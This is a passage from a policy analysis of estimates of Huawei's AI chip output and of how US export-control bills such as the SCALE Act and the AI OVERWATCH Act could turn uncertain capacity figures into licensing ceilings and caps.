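The US government can require Nvidia's customers to declare their chips, but it has to rely on estimates for chips made in China because it can't require the same of SMIC or Huawei. Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 range from about 200,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

### The chain of assumptions

Analysts who build an estimate from the factory up multiply several numbers together:

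good dies = wafers per year × share given to AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield

Packaging yield and memory supply then limit how many accelerators can be made from those dies. The capacity added is the number of accelerators multiplied by the rating of each.

SMIC publishes its total capacity in "eight-inch-equivalent" wafers, a misleading unit for counting AI chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the total as about 1.12 million a month at the end of September 2026. Ascend dies come from 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so this is about 500,000 12-inch wafers a month. Most of those carry ordinary chips made on old processes. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at only 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so treating the published number as a count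 of AI wafers would give an estimate almost 19 times too high. An estimate of China's capacity that covers only SMIC could also be too low, because Huawei is building factories of its own.

The share of its advanced capacity that SMIC uses for AI chips is a business decision, and SMIC can change it within months. Patel and colleagues' baseline has SMIC using at most 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies. This is hard to reconcile with their estimate of more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were plentiful. At two dies each and a packaging yield of 80 percent, 5 million 910Cs need 12.5 million good dies. To get that many from 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would need a die yield of 65 percent, which is higher than any published figure for an Ascend. At a yield of 30 percent, it would need about 43,000 wafers a month, nearly three-quarters of its advanced capacity. SMIC could therefore probably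 reach 5 million only if it made little besides Ascends.

Memory capacity needs a separate estimate, which depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI takes its wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Patel and colleagues' report. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Multiplying the year-end rate by twelve gives 360,000 wafers for 2026, but if the increase is steady, the total is about 210,000. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, so accelerators completed in 2026 use memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. That is at most about 110,000 wafers, less than a third of 360,000.

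Smuggled memory is the least certain input. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold HBM into China, treated any revenue above the normal level as smuggling, and divided that excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If the real price was $30, the estimate is twice as high as it should be.

### The estimates in one unit

The next table converts the main estimates to H100-equivalents by TPP, counting a 910C as 0.81, an Ascend 950 as 0.51 and a 910B as half a 910C. The estimates are for Huawei alone, except the Commerce Department's, which is for all of China.

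| Estimate | Published | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For 2025** | | | | |
| US Commerce Department, via McGuire | June 2025 | 200,000 | 160,000 | Official assessment; conversion assumes all are 910Cs |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 320,000 | High end of the public estimates he cites |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 650,000 | Twice his median |
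| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 590,000 | Dies and memory, including stockpiles |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 570,000 | Conversion assumes 610,000 are 910Cs |
| **For 2026** | | | | |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 | Chinese-made HBM only |
| The Substrate | 2026 | Not in chips | 180,000–270,000 | Ascends made in China |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | 2025 | 600,000 | 490,000 | Huawei's plan, 910C only |
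| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 1,000,000 | 660,000 | Half 910C, half 950 |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 2,000,000 | 1,310,000 | Twice his median |
| Tom's Hardware, via Epoch AI | 2026 | 750,000 | 380,000 | Huawei's target, 950PR only |
| Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI | 2026 | 1,500,000 | 760,000–1,210,000 | Huawei's expectation; depends on the mix |
| Epoch AI, median | 2026 | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | Each source of memory modelled separately |

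Production plans can rank differently by number of chips than by total computing power. Huawei's target for the 950PR is 150,000 chips higher than its plan for the 910C, but the 910Cs would add more computing power.

The Commerce Department gave Congress its figure of 200,000 in June 2025. Three months later, Patel and colleagues called it significantly off the mark, and their own figure was four times as high. McGuire based his estimates on the published range rather than on wafers. He took the high end of that range as his median and doubled it to show that Huawei was far behind Nvidia even on assumptions that favoured Huawei.

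McGuire seems to have misread one of his sources. He credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but its September report gave roughly that forecast for 2026 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. His high case for 2025, which he describes as double the highest public estimate, was therefore about the same as a published estimate. His main conclusion still holds, since even 800,000 chips would have given Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power that year.

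The close agreement between Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI on 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI takes much of its memory data from SemiAnalysis. An error in that data would affect both estimates.

The Substrate, a blog, forecast that China would acquire AI computing capacity equal to 320,000 B300s in 2026, including imports, with a 90 percent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. Ascends made in China accounted for about a quarter of that, or 80,000 B300-equivalents. This is 180,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed or 270,000 by TPP, so the whole range in the table's row comes from the choice of unit. Licensed H200s accounted for about 60 percent of the forecast total. But in August Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026),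 and Nvidia later stopped selling them. The import forecast is therefore probably much further off than the Ascend forecast.

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement about 2026 is about memory. The two main models almost agree on Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects enough for 240,000 accelerators, just below Patel and colleagues' range. But one model's published total is at most 300,000 accelerators, while the other's is 1.5 million.

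Epoch AI gets from 240,000 accelerators to 1.5 million by adding 430,000 that use stockpiled HBM, 80,000 that use HBM smuggled in 2026, and 750,000 950PRs, which use slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale. Huawei still used it in the 950PR, which is designed for the prefill stage, where bandwidth matters less. Someone who accepts Epoch AI's chip count could still agree with Patel and colleagues about how useful the 950PRs are for other work.

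Yield and factory allocation explain less of the gap, because Epoch AI's model for 2026 starts from the supply of memory and mostly assumes there are enough dies. They matter much more in Patel and colleagues' estimate of 5 million, which removes the memory limit.

Several well-known ratios also differ because they compare different things. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output of computing power at about 25 times Huawei's, but Nvidia sells to the whole world. IFP, a think tank in Washington, calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or illegally. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, projects a ratio of only 6 in 2027 without stricter controls. It compares all the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including chips they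 rent abroad. A law about China's total capacity needs something like Rhodium Group's comparison. Huawei's output is only one input to that comparison and only part of China's production. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power Chinese chipmakers produce, which would put national production in 2026 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 for Huawei alone.

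### When yield matters

Reported die yields for large Chinese AI chips range from about 20 to 50 percent. How much this range affects a capacity estimate depends on memory supply.

Suppose a foundry allocates 5,000 wafers a month to an accelerator like the 910C, which has two dies and eight stacks of HBM, and that the packaging yield is 80 percent. At 80 candidate dies per wafer, the foundry starts 4.8 million dies a year.

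| Die yield | Good dies | Accelerators, memory plentiful | Accelerators, 6 million stacks | Accelerators, 2 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 960,000 | 384,000 | 384,000 | 200,000 |
| 30% | 1,440,000 | 576,000 | 576,000 | 200,000 |
| 40% | 1,920,000 | 768,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| 50% | 2,400,000 | 960,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |

If memory is plentiful, the uncertainty about yield makes estimated output vary by a factor of two and a half, from about 310,000 to 780,000 H100-equivalents. With 2 million memory stacks, output is 200,000 accelerators at every yield in the table, and yield would have to fall below about 10 percent to reduce it.

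In the second situation, where the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits output, an official would learn more from studying memory factories than from following rumours about SMIC. If HBM supply could be from 1 to 3 million stacks, output could be from 100,000 to 300,000 accelerators.

Yield is still uncertain, and it determines how many dies are left in the die bank. After making 200,000 accelerators, the foundry's customer has 460,000 dies left over if the yield is 20 percent and 1.9 million if it is 50 percent. If the customer then obtained enough HBM, it could make 184,000 more accelerators in the first case and 760,000 in the second. An official can therefore ignore yield when estimating this year's output, but not when deciding whether to relax the controls on HBM.

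### Evidence from late 2026

Outsiders can check these models against recent reports. According to *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 910C supernodes in a little over a year. If each is a full CloudMatrix with 384 chips, that is at least 384,000 910Cs. This total makes the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 for 2025 look low, especially since Huawei also sells 910Cs in smaller systems. It doesn't disprove that figure, because it covers part of 2026 and comes from the seller.

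The same article reports that Huawei began deploying the 950DT on its own cloud service in August. Huawei was still testing the supernodes built around the chip, however, and expected to supply the supernodes in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 320,000 of these chips. If most of them are delayed until 2027, the estimate falls from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 720,000.

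Demand for the chip is strong. UDN reports that some companies' Ascend orders from the past two months won't arrive until the second half of 2027. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. A long wait is good evidence of a shortage, but it's hard to infer Huawei's output from it, because the November export rule would have lengthened the wait even if production had been rising.

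Market shares are easy to misread in a similar way. In December 2025, TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the figure at nearly 90 percent. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese companies made more chips than TrendForce had expected. If Chinese and foreign companies each sell 500 chips, the Chinese share is 50 percent. If foreign sales fall to 56, the Chinese share rises to about 90 percent with no change in Chinese production.

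The performance a chip delivers for its TPP is also changing. DeepSeek published results in which a 950DT ran its models at 30 to 40 percent of the speed of Nvidia's B200, according to UDN, although the 950DT has only 22 percent of the B200's TPP. A Chinese outlet that compared the results with Nvidia's public test data put the 950DT slightly ahead of the H200, which has almost twice its TPP. These results are for running models on software that DeepSeek tuned itself, and performance in training may be very different.

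Forecasts for 2027 also need revising. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year, since the next chip, the 960, wasn't due until the fourth quarter. Huawei now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter, according to The Straits Times, and says each generation roughly doubles the computing power of the last. In McGuire's median case of 2 million chips, replacing half the 950s with 960s would raise the total from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 1.5 million, but Huawei may not be able to make a million 960s.

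### What a legal rule can do with a range

A licensing officer has to approve or refuse an application even when the estimate of a country's capacity is a range, so the law needs some way to turn that range into a decision.

**Using the midpoint** is simple and looks neutral, but the midpoint may be a number that nobody believes. Patel and colleagues give figures of 300,000 910Cs if memory is scarce and 5 million if it is plentiful. The midpoint, 2.65 million, fits neither situation. A midpoint makes more sense within a single model, such as Epoch AI's, where most of the inputs vary around a central value.

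Using the cautious end of a range of estimates is difficult because which end is cautious depends on the rule. One law might let American companies sell China as much computing power as China makes for itself. Another might cap China's total additions for the year at 2 million H100-equivalents and let imports supply whatever China doesn't make. The next table applies both laws to three estimates for 2026.

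| Estimate of Chinese production | Exports allowed if they may match production | Exports allowed under a total cap of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (Patel and colleagues, low end) | 200,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 880,000 (Epoch AI) | 880,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 1,310,000 (McGuire, high case) | 1,310,000 | 690,000 |

An official worried about security should use the low estimate under the matching rule but the high estimate under the cap. A statute that told the Commerce Department only to "estimate conservatively" would not settle which estimate to use, and lawyers could reasonably argue for either. The SCALE Act's test of whether Chinese production meets a quarter of demand raises the same difficulty.

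The Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 was 200,000 chips. If the true number was about 800,000, a matching rule based on that estimate would have been four times too strict, and a cap based on it would have let in too many American chips.

The government could publish an interval, approve applications that would be safe anywhere in it, refuse those that would be unsafe anywhere in it, and examine the rest individually. Under the matching rule, it would routinely approve the first 200,000 H100-equivalents and refuse anything above 1.3 million. Companies could plan around those limits, and outsiders could check the interval against later evidence. But with a range this wide, most large applications would fall in the middle, where officials have the most discretion. Explaining the interval in detail might also reveal to China how the United States gets its information.

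One option is to put the burden of proof on the applicant. American law already does this in the foundry rule of January 2025, which presumes that a chip made on an advanced process is a controlled accelerator until someone shows otherwise. That works tolerably well because a foundry can count the transistors on its own chips. Nvidia has no comparable way to prove SMIC's yield. If Nvidia had to show that Huawei could make a certain number of chips, it could offer press reports and Huawei's own announcements, but an official could reject all of them. Since neither Nvidia nor the official can inspect SMIC's production, the choice of who bears the burden of proof would mostly determine the outcome.

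For a rule that matches exports to production, the low end of a published interval seems the best choice, provided the government has to revise it every few months. If the estimate proves too low, the government can raise it and allow the remaining sales later, but chips exported because an estimate was too high are hard to get back. Delaying sales also does some harm, though, and the two sides of the export debate disagree about how much.

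### Who gains from high and low estimates

Nvidia benefits when officials believe Huawei is strong, because if Huawei can supply China anyway, refusing an export licence costs an American company money and achieves little. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China's AI market is worth $50 billion and "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and The Korea Times notes Nvidia's financial interest in reopening it.

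Low estimates of Huawei's current production don't refute his argument, because a small protected industry can still become a large one. In prepared remarks for a congressional interview on 1 December 2026, he warned that restrictions give Chinese companies a protected home market where they can develop competing products before selling them abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. He compared this to the contest over 5G telephone networks. He also accepted that national security must set the limits on exports.

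Supporters of the controls usually prefer low estimates, which suggest that the controls work. McGuire draws this conclusion, and calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Chinese developers, also opposes the sales. According to The Korea Times, he argued in January that they would boost China's own chip industry, the opposite of Huang's prediction.

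But high estimates can also support the case for export controls. Patel and colleagues think SMIC could make dies for millions of Ascends, so they argue for stricter controls on memory and equipment. The Trump administration has used both low and high assessments of China's capacity. Its Commerce Department gave the lowest figure for 2025, and six months later the administration approved H200 sales, partly because of concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor, according to McGuire.

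Huang's argument is weakest over the next year or two. Huawei is short of memory rather than buyers, since customers already wait about a year for some Ascends. Sending it Nvidia's former customers won't produce any more HBM in 2027. Beijing also didn't wait for a closed market before paying for new memory factories. Patel and colleagues report that a state fund started in May 2024, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China, invested $2 billion in CXMT.

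Huang may have a point over a longer period, but the estimates can't settle it. In Rhodium Group's model of strict enforcement through 2030, the American lead in computing power grows to 17 times if China struggles to expand its chip production and shrinks to 5 times if the expansion goes well. Under a more permissive policy, the lead ranges only from 5 to 3 times, because Chinese companies would get more of their computing power from American chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, against fewer than 1 million in 2026. If strict controls made that expansion much more likely, they would reduce the lead they had created. Neither Huang nor his critics have shown how large that effect is.

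If a law tied American chip exports to Chinese production, Huawei would have less reason to publicize its output. Ambitious targets now help it win customers and make the export controls look like a failure. Under such a law, each announcement of higher output would also let Nvidia sell more chips to Huawei's customers. Huawei might then say much less about how many chips it makes, and estimates of Chinese capacity would lose one of their few sources inside China.

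## Export ceilings tied to what a rival can make

A rolling technical threshold is an export ceiling that lets American companies sell chips no more than slightly better than the best one the rival makes in volume. The ceiling rises as the rival's best chip improves. Under such a rule, which chips Nvidia may sell would depend on an uncertain estimate of Huawei's output.

### From Moolenaar's letter to the SCALE Act

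Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China (2025) proposed tying export ceilings to the chips China can make in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary. He objected to limits based on American technology, such as selling China the fourth-best American chip or one with half the performance of the best, because he thought they would let Chinese AI develop much faster. He wanted to base the ceiling on an annual intelligence assessment of Chinese chips, using TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. To limit quantity as well, he proposed capping China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's.

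He introduced a bill based on the letter, H.R. 8306, in the U.S. Congress as the *SCALE Act* (2026) on 15 April 2026. Its operative wording matches the U.S. Congress discussion draft of the day before. The bill halves the 10 percent figure and sets these tests:

- A chip for export may have at most 110 percent of the performance of the most capable chip that qualifies.
- To qualify, a chip must be in "sustained serial production", at a volume that could fill at least 25 percent of annual demand for AI hardware in China, Russia, Iran and the other countries of concern.
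- If no chip qualifies, the Commerce Department denies every application.
- The ceiling can't fall from one assessment to the next unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific security threat requires it.
- The Department presumes denial if a sale would take these countries' total above 5 percent of the AI hardware in the United States.

A chip under the ceiling still might not get a licence. The bill says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to approve sales. The committee's summary, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), adds that companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List would remain restricted.

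The American Institute of Physics's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill tracker PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* (2026) shows it in committee without a vote. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to The Korea Times. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it.

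### How yield decides whether exports open

The bill doesn't mention yield, but officials who estimate Huawei's output from wafers would need it to apply the production test.

Suppose Chinese factories process 60,000 wafers a year for one accelerator, with 80 dies on each wafer and two dies in each accelerator. Buyers in the countries of concern want 4 million accelerators a year. The factories start 4.8 million dies, enough for 2.4 million accelerators, or 60 percent of demand, if every die works. Ignoring packaging losses, the share of demand they can fill is therefore 0.6 times the die yield.

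| Die yield | Accelerators | Share of demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480,000 | 12% | All applications denied |
| 40% | 960,000 | 24% | All applications denied |
| 45% | 1,080,000 | 27% | Exports possible up to the ceiling |

The chip qualifies once its yield reaches about 42 percent. Published yields for large Chinese AI dies range from about 20 to 50 percent, so they can't establish whether such a chip qualifies. One percentage point of yield adds only 24,000 accelerators, but an increase from 41 to 42 percent changes what the law allows from no chips at all to chips as good as the rival's best.

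If one package in five fails, the die yield has to reach 52 percent to meet the test, so an official who ignored packaging losses could allow exports when the test hadn't been met. A shortage of memory might keep the chip from qualifying at any yield. With one in five packages failing, a million working 910Cs would need 10 million stacks of HBM, five times what Patel and colleagues expected China's main supplier to make in 2026.

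Reports of total output don't settle the matter either. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, says Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* cites a leaked transcript, allegedly of DeepSeek's founder, that puts Huawei's capacity at about 750,000 for the whole year. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it. If demand is 4 million a year, Huawei would meet 29 percent of it at the annual rate implied by Townhall's figure, and 19 percent at the leaked figure.

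### What 110 percent of an Ascend 910C would permit

If the 910C qualified, its TPP of 12,800 would set a TPP ceiling of 14,080, and its memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second would set a bandwidth ceiling of 3.52 terabytes per second.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Under both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2.0 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | No, too much bandwidth |
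| H100, PCIe version | 12,104 | 2.0 | Yes |
| H100, main version | 15,832 | 3.35 | No, TPP too high |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | No, over both |

So crossing the 25 percent line would let Nvidia apply to sell the slower H100 but not the H200, which the January 2026 rule already allows case by case. The bill also requires a measure of interconnect bandwidth, which could exclude more chips. Even at its most permissive, a ceiling based on the 910C would be much tighter than the current one.

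Whether the H20 passes the bill's test may depend on a drafting slip. The third required metric is "memory capacity bandwidth", which isn't a standard term, and the committee's summary calls it "memory capacity". If the metric is capacity, the H20 passes, because its usual 96 gigabytes are well below the 910C's 128.

People can also misread the 110 percent. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that American companies could sell chips "up to 110% more powerful" than a rival's, which would set the TPP ceiling at 26,880, above the H200's TPP.

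### What counts as demand, and as one chip

The bill doesn't specify whether to measure demand in chips or in performance. At a 40 percent yield, the factories make 960,000 accelerators, which fill 24 percent of demand by number. If buyers want 4 million chips as fast as an H200, that output is only 19 percent of demand by TPP. If they want 4 million chips as fast as an Ascend 950, it is 38 percent, which is enough to open exports. The yield needed to open exports is about 52 percent in the first case and 26 percent in the second.

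It is also unclear whether demand means what buyers want or what they buy. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators and received 16,000. If officials counted purchases, almost any popular Chinese chip would pass the 25 percent test whenever the United States stopped exporting, because Chinese chips would then make up nearly all purchases. Counting what buyers want makes more sense, but customers often order more than they need in a shortage.

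An "individual item" also has to reach 25 percent by itself. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs, or 19, 11 and 8 percent of demand for 4 million chips. Together they would meet more than a third of demand, but no model qualifies, so the Department would have to deny every application. The two 950s share a compute die, and if officials counted them as one item, it would reach 27 percent. Officials would then have to decide which version's memory sets the ceiling.

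A better test would add up all the chips that reach a given level of performance. By Epoch AI's numbers, chips with a TPP of at least 8,000 could fill 38 percent of demand, but chips with at least 12,800 could fill only 11 percent. The ceiling would be 110 percent of 8,000, or 8,800, no matter how Huawei divided its output among models.

The bill counts only chips that Chinese factories physically fabricate, which presumably excludes a 910C with dies from TSMC. It doesn't mention memory, so a 910C with Chinese dies and stockpiled Korean HBM would seem to count. Officials could argue that production isn't "sustained" if it depends on a shrinking stockpile.

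### When no chip qualifies any longer

Suppose the 910C qualifies one year and sets a ceiling of 14,080. The next year Huawei moves half its production to the 950, and no model reaches 25 percent. Under one clause, the Department must then deny every application, but under another, the ceiling may "in no case" fall without a written finding. An exporter could argue that denying every application lowers the ceiling to zero and therefore requires the finding. The more natural reading is that the ceiling stays at 14,080 but the Department denies all applications until a chip qualifies again.

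The ban on lowering the ceiling has more effect when only a weaker chip qualifies. If the 950PR became the only qualifying chip, 110 percent of its TPP would be 8,800, but the ceiling would stay at 14,080, which is 176 percent of its TPP.

It would also preserve mistakes. If officials overestimated yield and set the ceiling higher than any Chinese chip justified, discovering the error wouldn't obviously count as a "specific and identified national security threat". The Secretary could still refuse individual licences, but the published ceiling would remain too high and companies would plan around it. The bill ought to let the Secretary lower the ceiling to correct an error.

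### The 5 percent test

This may make no practical difference, because China could already be over 5 percent of the American total. Rhodium Group projects a six-to-one American lead in 2027, which would put China at about 17 percent. Like the bill, that projection includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, Lin Junyang of the Chinese technology company Alibaba said American computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger", which would put China between 1 and 10 percent.

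Smuggled chips make the total harder to measure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records sending to China. Some of the gap has legitimate causes, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it sent them, and the category includes ordinary servers.

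At the efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. It would run about 1.1 million actual H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. For those chips alone to stay under 5 percent of the US total, the United States would need between 21 and 34 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's worldwide output in 2026 is about 22 million, according to Epoch AI's figures.

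The bill applies the 5 percent test to each metric separately, which makes it stricter than a test of TPP alone. A 910C has 24 percent of a B300's TPP but 40 percent of its memory bandwidth. If China had only 910Cs and the United States only B300s, China could be at 4 percent by TPP and almost 7 percent by bandwidth, and the presumption of denial would apply.

### Hiding and exaggerating output

If the Chinese government wanted American chips, it could try to overstate production of its best chip and understate its companies' demand. It has some control over visible demand because its planning agency approves each H200 purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware. But overstating production would also bring China's estimated total closer to 5 percent, so the most useful deception would be to overstate production of the best chip and hide production of the others.

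A government that didn't want American chips would have little reason to lie, since it could refuse them itself. But Huawei would benefit from appearing to produce little. It could keep Nvidia out of its home market without hiding anything, by dividing its output among enough models to hold each one below 25 percent.

A rolling threshold would also give Chinese designers a reason to overstate their chips' speeds. Huawei has published two speeds for the 910C, and the ceiling would be 13,235 or 14,080 depending on which is used. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that under the 2022 rule, chip sellers could instead understate link speeds or sell chips with speeds that buyers could change later. Officials can check a claimed speed fairly easily by getting hold of a chip and testing it, but they can't check a year's output that way.

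Exaggerated output is the more serious risk, because the ceiling can't easily fall and a rival would need to fool the assessors only once.

### The dispute over dependence

Moolenaar argues that the threshold would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware while giving them little they couldn't buy at home. One aim in the bill's statement of policy is to crowd out Chinese chipmakers with American chips. In his letter, he also proposed letting Chinese users rent chips up to the same ceiling from American cloud companies, which would keep logs and stop attempts to train the most advanced models.

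The production test undermines the aim of crowding out Chinese chipmakers. It blocks all American sales while the Chinese maker is small, when competition would hurt it most, and allows them only after the maker can fill a quarter of demand. A supporter could argue that a slightly better American chip might still take revenue from an established maker, but that requires Beijing to let the chips in. Tom's Hardware reports that China bars foreign accelerators from state-funded data centres, and that ByteDance and Tencent received only about 10,000 H200s each on the mainland, out of allowances of up to 100,000.

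According to Lawfare, McGuire argues that the only sensible policy is to ban exports of all AI chips to China, because the January rule's safeguards won't stop China's AI industry from catching up or its military from using the chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power when they train leading models. The 110 percent ceiling reduces how much each chip helps, but a company short of computing power benefits from more chips of any quality, and only the 5 percent test addresses that.

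Huang makes the opposite criticism, that controls help the competitors they are meant to hold back. The former congressman who wrote in Townhall voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he fears the same will happen with chips. He was arguing against other bills, but his point applies to any ceiling. The Chinese telecom analyst Ma Jihua, in Global Times, also expects a long halt in Nvidia's sales to speed up the move to domestic chips.

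A rolling threshold is a partial answer, because the ceiling rises as Chinese chips improve. It doesn't help in the years before a chip qualifies for export, when buyers would be getting used to Huawei's software. But extra demand would do little for Huawei in the near term, while it is short of memory.

The disagreement depends on whether China would make fewer of its own chips if it could buy American ones. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require the government to answer that question. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases suggest that China would not make fewer.

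### A ceiling a fixed distance behind the American frontier

The AI OVERWATCH Act itself uses fixed numbers, which are easy to apply but need repeated revision. As introduced, it would ban sales to China of any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and of any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. In a statement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the Act's sponsor described the version in the Senate's defence bill as an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. In December, Eastland described the version heading for the final package as lasting at least that long.

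An export ceiling with a fixed lag would update automatically. For example, the government might let American companies sell China chips as good as the best American chip of four years earlier. Suppose the best American chip scores 54,000 in 2026, as the B300 does, and the top score doubles every two years. The ceiling would then be 13,500 in 2026, almost the same as 110 percent of a 910C's score. By 2030 it would be 54,000, and the two rules could give very different ceilings.

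| Rival's best volume chip in 2030 | Ceiling at 110 percent | Ceiling with a four-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12,800 (no progress) | 14,080 | 54,000 |
| 51,200 (four times better) | 56,320 | 54,000 |
| 102,400 (eight times better) | 112,640 | 54,000 |

If the rival makes no progress, the lag lets it buy chips four times as good as its own, which Moolenaar objected to. This matters if the gap is growing. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire said the best American chip was about four times as good as the best Chinese one and that the two companies' plans would widen the gap. If the rival advances quickly, the lag instead blocks American companies from selling chips no better than those the rival already makes.

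An important advantage of the lag is that an exporter needs only a chip's launch date and datasheet to apply it. Nobody has to estimate SMIC's yield, and Huawei can't change the ceiling by altering its output or its announcements. American companies could try to start the lag period early by launching a chip in tiny numbers, but a rule could measure the lag from the first large shipment, which the seller can document.

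If the rule used the lower of the two ceilings, the lag would limit the damage from an exaggerated estimate of Chinese output, and the 110 percent test would stop American progress from raising the ceiling when Chinese chips had not improved. But if China caught up quickly, American sellers would lose sales of chips comparable to those their customers could buy from Huawei.

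## Limits on total capacity: number of chips or computed performance

A cap on the performance of each chip does not limit how many chips a buyer can order. To limit a country's or a company's total computing power, a government needs a unit it can add up. American officials faced this problem long before AI chips, when buyers could get around limits on exports of fast computers by linking slow ones.

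### From MTOPS to adjusted peak performance

In the 1990s the United States classified computers for export by millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* noted that a higher MTOPS figure means more raw speed in principle but doesn't show how well a machine runs a particular application. TPP has the same weakness today.

The more serious problem was that the limit applied to one computer at a time. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it couldn't stop countries from linking slower, uncontrolled computers into a cluster faster than anything they could legally buy. Suppose the limit was 10,000 MTOPS and a buyer ordered 50 machines rated at 2,000 each. Every sale would be legal, and even if linking the machines wasted half their speed, the cluster would run at five times the limit.

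The government responded partly by raising the limit. A 2001 Commerce Department rule, reposted by vLex, lifted it to 85,000 MTOPS for one group of countries, on the grounds that buyers could already get that performance by clustering personal computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) later found that the government had not adequately justified changes to the threshold. CRS's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defined a high performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of ordinary workstations or personal computers, but a customs officer can recognise only the single machine.

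On 24 April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, as BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains. The new formula takes each processor's peak speed on 64-bit numbers, multiplies it by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, or by 0.3 for other kinds, and adds up the results. This was simpler to calculate, but buyers could still link machines after the sale.

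Adjusted peak performance is also a poor measure of AI chips because it counts 64-bit operations, and these chips mostly work with much shorter numbers. Nvidia lists the H100 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and the newer B300 at a little over 1 trillion. Under the 2006 formula, the B300 is about fifty times slower than the H100, but under TPP it is more than three times faster. A total based on ratings designed for one kind of computing can therefore be badly wrong when the chips are used for another.

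### Four units for one cap

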